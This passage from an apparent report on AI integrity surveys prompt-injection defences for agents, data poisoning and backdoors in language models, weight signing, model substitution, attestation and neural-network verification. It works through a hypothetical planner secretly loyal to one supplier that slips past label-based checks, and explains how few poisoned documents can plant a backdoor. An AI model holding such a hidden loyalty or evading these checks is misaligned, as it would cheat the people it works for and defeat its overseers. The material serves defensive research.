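| CaMeL | Banking | 0 of 231 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori | Banking | 2 of 432 | not tested | 75.0% |
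| SPA | All of AgentDojo | 0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | Extension with reuse | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The checks stop nearly every attack, but most of these systems complete far fewer tasks as a result. Much of this loss comes from tasks that require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as reading a bill and paying it. Randori does better partly because its planner can endorse such text in advance. With Qwen3.7-plus, another model that Garby and colleagues tested, Randori also completed 75 per cent of tasks, but only 62.5 per cent without endorsement. The banking suite has only 16 user tasks, so the margins of error are wide.

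Both successful attacks on Randori exploited endorsement. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the system blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when the file is genuine.

The security scores also need some care. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the original plan would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance defeats most of these, so only the other 47 really test the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data will not have a list of future attacks.

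Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that measuring only task completion undervalues these defences. Many commercial agents ask a person before every consequential action, and labels can show which of these requests are unnecessary. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and rules, so that the planner can avoid plans the checks would block. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval. FIDES completed 57.1 per cent, and an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 35.1 per cent. Across all the tasks it completed, Prudentia needed about seven approvals on average, compared with 41 for FIDES.

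### Rules, exceptions and remaining channels

The guarantees in all these systems hold only if the labels on incoming data and the rules for each tool are correct, and every consequential call goes through the check. Under those conditions, the agent can still misread its task, but untrusted data cannot trigger a protected action or supply a protected detail such as a recipient, and secrets cannot reach a forbidden recipient by any route the system tracks.

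Somebody has to write the rules, and a tool can easily do more than its rule covers. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check on the agent's current label finds nothing secret, because the agent has not yet read the ledger. APPA instead checks the label that the context would have after the call. Data from an unlabelled tool counts as unknown and may circulate until an action requires a definite label. APPA then refuses the action unless an approved procedure supplies one. This lets a company introduce labels gradually, but it still has to describe each tool correctly.

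Designers try to keep exceptions narrow. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a file path taken from an untrusted log may fill a file-path field after validation, but it cannot mark a change as approved. APPA can approve a single call, exactly as written, without approving later calls. Prudentia's exceptions are broader. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the whole email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues point out that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, which favours the single endorsement. However, a user who misses a bad item in the email approves it along with the rest. Even a narrow exception lets an attacker choose any false value within the permitted range.

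Covert channels also remain. FIDES tracks data but not the choices that depend on it, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls may infer part of a secret. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. LLMbda tracks such choices, but an observer may still learn something about the secret from whether a run finishes. APPA's proofs do not cover leaks through timing. The manager's exception is also a channel, since a choice among eight free hours can convey up to three bits.

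### A planner with a hidden aim

Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. assume that the planner is trustworthy, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures from the threats they address. If the planner is instead secretly loyal to Norwood, and the manager asks it to order paper from any supplier in the register, it can choose Norwood every time. Because it has read only trusted text, its choice is labelled trusted and the gateway accepts the order.

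Secrecy labels can restrain even this planner, because ordinary software attaches them. If Norwood may not read the calendar, and the gateway checks that the recipients of every message may read its contents, the planner cannot send Norwood the calendar. But Kolluri and colleagues use a looser rule for tools that send data, which allows a message if the recipients may read the contents or if the planner decided to send it while its context was trusted. The second condition treats the planner's decision as a deliberate release on the user's behalf, which is reasonable only if the planner is honest.

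APPA and LLMbda do not rely on the model's honesty. In LLMbda, a plan without endorsements has to obey the tools' rules even if an attacker fully controls the planner. But the planner can still choose among the suppliers the rules permit, and a dishonest planner could write endorsements into its plan unless something else restricts them.

Separating the models gives some protection against backdoors. A trigger in an email that the planner never reads cannot set off a backdoor in the planner, but a trigger in the manager's own request would still reach the planner. Labels record where a model's input came from, not what training put into its weights.

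## Protecting training data and model weights from hidden changes

Permissions and labels restrict a model after it is built. To keep hidden behaviour out in the first place, a developer has to control who can change the model, its training data and the software that handles both. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why this is hard in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

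Thompson described a compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it put both alterations into the new version. He could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who inspected the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but the login program they built would still accept his password. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code does not protect people who build it with tools they cannot trust.

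A reader's note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture cites a countermeasure from a later doctoral dissertation. A checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler has no hidden changes, the two should match bit for bit.

A language model also has a source, its training data and code, which the training run turns into weights. But two training runs on the same data usually give different weights, so a mismatch after retraining would not prove that someone had tampered with the original. Nobody can read the weights to see what the run added, either. Developers therefore have to protect each stage as it happens.

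*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out four approaches. Infrastructure security keeps unauthorised people from changing data, weights and software. Data auditing searches the training data for planted material and records where the data came from. Model auditing examines the model itself, and AI control limits and monitors a model in use in case it has been compromised. The first two apply while developers are building and serving the model. Suppose Norwood, the supplier in the earlier examples, wants to give the model behind the purchasing manager's agent a secret loyalty.

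### Collecting the data

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Norwood could therefore attempt *data poisoning*, planting material in the training data to change how the model behaves. It would not need access to the developer's computers, but it could not be sure that its material would survive filtering or have the intended effect.

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (short pieces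 of text) per weight, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained each combination three times.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

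Gibberish output is easy to measure but would be useless to Norwood. Favouring one supplier without attracting notice is a more complex behaviour, and the study does not show how many documents it would take. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The finding that the number of documents matters more than their share is therefore firmer than the figure of 250 documents.

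Developers filter training data to remove suspicious documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. If 250 documents have to get through, an attacker must plant 250,000. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, that is 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent of the 100 trillion they assume for a very large model. They give 0.00029 per cent because they assume shorter documents. The share is still tiny, but Norwood would have to plant a thousand times as many documents, which somebody is more likely to notice. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the study.

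Filters also remove good text, and one that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of this data would discard a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects some recently discovered forms of disguised data poisoning.

Provenance records help when a filter has missed poisoned data. For each document, the developer records the web address and time of collection or, if the text was generated, which model wrote it. If someone later finds that a source was poisoned, the developer can identify the documents from that source and the models trained on them.

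### Hashes and logs

These records are useful only if nobody can quietly change the data afterwards. A *cryptographic hash* makes such changes visible:

1. The developer runs a file through a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number 256 bits long.
2. The developer stores this number, the hash, where people who can change the file cannot change the hash.
3. Later, anyone with the file can run the function again and compare the results.

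Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A match therefore shows that this is the file the developer hashed, but not that the file was clean at the time. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the industry standards body C2PA, suggests keeping a dataset's hash in a signed record so that users can check for poisoning. This check reveals only material added after the hash was made, so it would miss Norwood's documents if the developer had already collected them.

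After the first stage of training, developers use mostly private data, so Norwood would probably need help from an employee or contractor. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than text from the web. They recommend requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and logging each change. They would also divide knowledge of the filters among several teams, so that no employee knows how to get past all of them, and regularly test the filters on known bad samples.

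In a simple tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. But the log also preserves entries that were false when written, a weakness it shares with the agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. Two-person approval fails if both people work for Norwood or if one can overrule the other. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, and Forethought wants strict rules on access to the training process to apply to executives too.

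Hashes do little to protect the weights during training, because each step changes them and there is no fixed version to compare with. A developer could save every version, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead adapts spot checks, in which an auditor verifies a random sample of the work, to fine-tuning and to the model's later use. If someone has tampered with 1 per cent of the steps, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But such a check only confirms that the computer carried out the steps correctly, so it would not detect a poisoned document in the approved data.

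### Signing the finished weights

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so a hash can again detect changes to them. Norwood can now only replace the stored weights with a poisoned copy. An intruder who can do this may also be able to replace the hash, so the developer adds a *digital signature*. The developer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

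*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. A model consists of many files, including weights and settings, and may come with datasets. The developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list. A customer checks the signature, then hashes each file and compares the hashes with the list.

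If everything matches, the customer knows that someone with the developer's key signed exactly these files. The check would still succeed if Norwood had stolen the key, or if its accomplice had poisoned the model before the developer signed it.

### Checking which model answers

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each release, with an independent check that the released weights match the authorised version. The purchasing manager cannot make this check because she uses the model over the internet and never receives its files. The company that runs it could serve a different model from the one auditors examined, either to save money or to favour Norwood.

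Such substitution probably happens already. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers. On one medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The identification tests are probabilistic, and a pass applies only to the period of testing.

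Less drastic substitutions are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a stronger test for substitution by a different model. When a provider secretly used another model for 10 per cent of requests, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 per cent of the time. A company that switched models only when a customer asked about paper suppliers could keep substitutions far below 10 per cent of requests.

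*Remote attestation* checks the model's identity directly. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region of a chip that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to link a model in service to an audit. The steps below add a check against old statements that Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe:

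1. The developer and an auditor send the weights and the audit, both encrypted, to a protected region.
2. The chip hashes the software running there. That software hashes the weights and the audit, then runs the audit.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the result, using a key that nobody can extract from it. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a company later serves the model from another protected region, the software there hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the audited ones.
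5. The manager's computer sends a new random number, which the chip includes in a fresh signed statement. Her computer checks the signature, the hashes and the number, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.
6. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to her question, the model and the audit result.

If all the checks succeed, the manager has strong evidence that a genuine chip is running the audited weights. She does not learn whether the audit was any good, because attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. If the audit missed a loyalty to Norwood, the checks can still succeed while she uses a model that has it.

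The evidence also depends on the chip's maker and, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, on up-to-date reference values. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop attackers who have physical access to the machine. But *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reported an attack that uses such access to defeat the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The company that runs the model, which is the party the manager wants to check, often has this access.

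The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors and paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the protected region and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Cai and colleagues used a graphics processor with built-in protection. The protection reduced output by less than 3 per cent when the processor handled 64 requests at once and by 15 per cent when it handled one. Both teams tested small models. Providers would also have to adopt the technology and publish hashes for customers to compare.

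### Whether integrity is neglected

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention compared with keeping the weights secret. For secrecy, developers can use *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that describes likely attackers and sets security levels, but Banerjee and Aarne say there is no equivalent for integrity. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise calls secret loyalties a neglected threat.

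The claim is too strong for finished weights. The signing format has existed since 2025, NVIDIA signs model versions with it, and several research groups are working on attestation. Measures against theft also help, since an intruder who cannot reach the weights cannot copy or replace them. It is less clear how many people will use the tools. In ordinary software, where signing is much older, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on only 9.65 per cent of 399,520 code changes submitted by users.

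The claim is more convincing for training. Keeping the weights secret does not protect against poisoned web pages, filters miss some kinds of poisoned data, and there is no practical way yet to verify the whole of a large training run.

There is little evidence of real attacks. *AI Integrity* cites one case, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. Its source for the case is an account he co-wrote. Banerjee argues elsewhere that victims are reluctant to publicise such attacks. That could explain why so few are known, but it also means nobody can tell from public reports how common the attacks are.

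### Behaviour that nobody planted

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A model can meet this definition and still have concealed behaviour, because honest training can produce it by accident. Suppose the developer rewards the model for arranging meetings quickly, and Norwood answers emails faster than its rivals do. The model might learn to favour Norwood, although nobody at either company intended it to.

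In that case the data comes from known sources, two people approved every change, the signature is valid, and the manager's computer confirms that she is using the audited model. All these records are correct, but the agent still gives Norwood the best appointments. Someone has to examine the model itself to discover this, or to discover a planted loyalty that got past every safeguard. Theorems about undetectable backdoors limit what such an examination can find.

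## Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification, unlike testing, covers inputs that nobody has tried. To verify a neural network, a person specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a *verifier* searches for a proof that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. The verifier may find a proof, find a *counterexample* (an input in the set whose output breaks the condition), or run out of time without an answer.

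### A network with two hidden units

The method is easiest to follow on a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can each be any number from 0 to 1. It computes two intermediate values, h1 and h2, and an output y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, z), called a *ReLU* and also used in many real networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. Testing a million pairs of inputs without seeing a larger output would not prove this, because the next pair might still produce one.

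*Bound propagation* carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The simplest version uses intervals:

1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1.
2. Therefore h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The intervals do not account for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs. Whenever one of them is positive, the other is zero, so they can never both be 1.

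*Branch-and-bound* divides the inputs into parts and bounds the output on each part separately. Here the useful division is by the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 is at least x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 is less than x2, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so they prove the specification. The bound is also exact, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.9, this pair would have been a counterexample.

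A verifier can often avoid splitting by using better bounds. The difference d = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, max(0, d) is at most (1 + d)/2, and max(0, −d) is at most (1 − d)/2. When the verifier adds these two linear bounds, d cancels, which gives y ≤ 1 without separate cases. In larger networks, these linear bounds also leave some slack, and the verifier still has to split.

Splitting can require a very large amount of computation. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

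### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Before 2017, verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs either "no conflict" or advice to turn.

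Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first it allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, then it corrects these violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when these corrections are not enough, and in practice it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports no conflict if it is close and on a collision course.

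They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. Researchers long made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. They assumed that the worst-case time for this problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, but its algorithm doesn't help verifiers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula is far too large for any computer's memory.

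### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tools combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run on graphics processors.

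The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate is weak evidence of how well the tool works on large networks, because almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. A deliberately basic tool, which searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without splitting, solved 46 per cent of the problems.

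These five benchmarks from the main track show the range of networks and properties:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs that can vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The collision advice is safe in a given situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label |
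| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Changes to some or all pixels do not change an image's label |

VGG16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition. A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG16 problems are easier because they let only one pixel change. Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify than older designs because it uses more complicated functions than the ReLU. The vision-transformer benchmark therefore uses networks cut down to two or three layers.

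Even small image classifiers can be difficult to verify. One benchmark uses six networks trained to resist small changes to an image. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and left 2,994 undecided, including 14 per cent of the problems for one network. Another network labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0 per cent of all test images that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel.

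Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them. The organisers eventually want every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. This would also help with tools that no person wrote line by line, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

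### What a specification leaves out

A proof covers only the stated inputs, so better verifiers alone would not rule out concealed behaviour. Suppose the small network above had a third hidden value, max(0, x1 − 2), that also fed into the output. This value is zero whenever x1 is between 0 and 1, so the proof that y never exceeds 1 would still be valid, whatever the network did with larger inputs. Similarly, a proof restricted to the official speed profile could have shown that a Volkswagen diesel met emissions limits.

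Most VNN-COMP benchmarks cover a small region around known examples or part of the range of possible inputs. One exception, cersyve, covers every state in a bounded range for some simple control tasks, but its networks have only two to six inputs. Nobody can do the same for a language model, whose possible inputs include every text that fits in its context window.

Text also makes it hard to say which inputs belong in the set. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts these lists into two classes. One of its datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which a chatbot should answer honestly. The benchmark generates rewordings of a sentence and uses the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class.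 Other rewordings may fall outside the box. The proof also takes the 30 numbers as given, so it does not cover the much larger model that produced them.

Some specifications are relevant to hidden loyalties. Suppose the purchasing manager's company uses a small network to score bids, with price, delivery time, quality and the supplier's identity as inputs. A useful specification would require that two bids differing only in supplier always get the same score. The competition's original format could not express this comparison between two runs of one network, but the version introduced in 2026 can. A proof would rule out direct favouritism towards Norwood in the scores, although the network could still favour it indirectly, for instance by overvaluing a delivery time that only Norwood offers.

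The manager's agent writes emails and chooses meeting times, and nobody has a specification for doing that loyally. Proving that the agent has no hidden aim would require expressing that property as a condition on the network's numerical inputs and outputs. But the agent may give one of Norwood's rivals an inconvenient appointment because it is disloyal or because the calendar is full, and the output alone does not show which. A condition on the activations would be no easier to write, because nobody can say which patterns of activations amount to an aim.

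A proof about the network would be most valuable for the choices the agent makes within its permissions, since permissions cannot control those, but they are also the hardest choices to specify. A specification that forbids actions without mentioning aims is easier to write. "Never write to an address outside the company's register" is exact enough to prove, but the gateway can enforce this rule whatever the network does, so there is little reason to prove that the network obeys it. For some tasks, people can demand a proof of each output instead. Otherwise, they have to rely on statistical evidence from tests.

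### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains theorems about a narrower kind of concealed behaviour that is easy to define. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to approve or reject loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets anyone who has it reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, such as altering a few digits of the amount requested. The bank wants to know whether its classifier contains such a backdoor.

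Let h be a classifier from honest training and h′ one from the dishonest company. The bank may use any test D that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. D outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the problem's size. No efficient test then does noticeably better than guessing.

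Like most of modern cryptography, the black-box theorem assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, every method of training a classifier has a dishonest counterpart that plants a backdoor an examiner with black-box access can't detect. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This remains true if the examiner can read the weights, although the examiner might then be able to tell that somebody had added something. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

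The white-box theorems are stronger because even an examiner with white-box access, the training data and the random numbers used in training cannot tell the two classifiers apart. But they cover only two training methods. Both produce networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. One theorem, for hidden units that compute cosines, assumes that certain problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case. The other, for ReLUs, assumes that it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data.

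The white-box theorems show that an efficient examination that finds no backdoor cannot, in general, prove that a classifier from an untrusted source has none. They do not show that any existing model has an undetectable backdoor, and they do not cover language models, because developers train all the layers of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive further training.

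The white-box theorems also limit verifiers. In a backdoored classifier, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, so a correct verifier can never prove that small changes to an input leave its answer unchanged. If a fast verifier could prove this for honest classifiers from the same training method, it could be used to tell them from backdoored ones, which the theorems rule out. Any fast verifier must therefore fail on nearly all of the honest ones too. The VNN-COMP results are consistent with this, because the theorems concern problems of growing size, and a verifier can search a small network exhaustively.

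### The lattice results of November 2026

One of the white-box theorems depends on lattice problems being hard, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that cryptographers use two kinds of lattice, structured and generic. Structured lattices have extra algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The attack exploits these properties, which generic lattices lack.

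Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum attack on lattices built from a fixed number of structured components, each of size n. The number of steps is about n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows more slowly than earlier estimates suggested. Against the smallest versions of the current US standards, the attack would still take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

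The attack's enormous computing requirements protect today's encryption, but they would not protect the backdoor theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows with size. The theorem is safe because its assumption is about arbitrary lattices, and an algorithm for lattices with special structure does not solve the general problem. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group regards the findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices can resist quantum attack. Its members include Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers who proved the backdoor theorems.

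In *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, Simon (2026) had earlier presented a fast quantum method that would have mattered more, because it would also have solved problems about general lattices. Other cryptographers answered with a theorem that rules out his approach, and they have not withdrawn it since he revised his paper in October.

The other two theorems do not depend on lattices. The ReLU version relies on the planted-pattern problem, and the black-box theorem needs only a one-way function, which could come from another branch of mathematics.

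### Defences that do not depend on detection

If examination cannot find every backdoor, a customer can try to prevent backdoors or make them useless, for example by continuing to train the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this further training can fail, because for any network there is another of similar size that computes exactly the same function and that the standard training procedure leaves unchanged.

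The customer can instead demand proof that the company trained the model as agreed. The proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the training steps, because the white-box theorems hold even for a trainer who follows the agreed method on the agreed data and controls only the randomness. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also suits only a customer who can say exactly how to train the model, and many customers hire a company because they lack that expertise.

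Another defence works while the model is in use. The customer makes several copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and averages the answers. If a trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, it hardly affects the averaged answer. The customer therefore needs to know roughly how large a trigger might be. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

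Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. Their techniques draw on an idea called random self-reducibility, which works by replacing a question with random ones. Suppose the right answer to an input x is 5x, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The model answers correctly on every input from 0 to 100 except 20, where a backdoor makes it wrong. To get the answer for 20 safely, the defender does the following:

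1. Pick a random number r from 0 to 100.
2. Ask the model about r and about 20 + r.
3. Subtract the first answer from the second. If both are correct, the result is 5(20 + r) − 5r = 100, which is the right answer for 20.

Each question is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the chance that either one hits the backdoor is 2 in 101. The defender can repeat the procedure and take the most common result, without needing to know where the backdoor is or whether there is one.

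The method depends on the right answers having a known structure. In this example, they are multiples of the input. The method makes no assumption about the model, so a dishonest trainer cannot undermine it by disguising the weights. But nobody knows a comparable rule for the right reply to a supplier's email, so the purchasing manager could not protect her agent this way.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studied when it is possible to defend against backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick the trigger that is easiest to hide. Under this assumption, if the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning functions of that class from examples.

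With realistic limits on computing, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can sometimes protect a function that would be too hard to learn. Defence becomes impossible for classes of functions rich enough to allow *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Large neural networks are such a class in principle, since they can imitate ordinary programs. No defence can therefore work for every network an attacker could build, but one might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces. If a behaviour arose by accident, nobody has obfuscated it, so these theorems do not imply that an examiner cannot find it.

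## Checking by proof what an untrusted system produces

A customer who cannot tell whether a model is honest can still require a proof that its output is correct. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical, because every step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People can read and test a program of that size, so they can rely on the checker without understanding the model.

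George Necula applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Suppose the owner of a computer lets strangers supply small programs that filter network messages:

1. The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read the message it receives but no other memory.
2. The author of a filter sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program exactly what needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it.
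4. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the filter without monitoring it for breaches of the policy.

If somebody alters the filter on the way, the computer rejects the filter unless the proof is still valid for it, in which case the altered filter also obeys the policy. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the filter or why. Anderson's reference monitor checks each access as it happens, whereas a proof covers every run in advance.

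### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof's source code, but no paper. The code was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break, but the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

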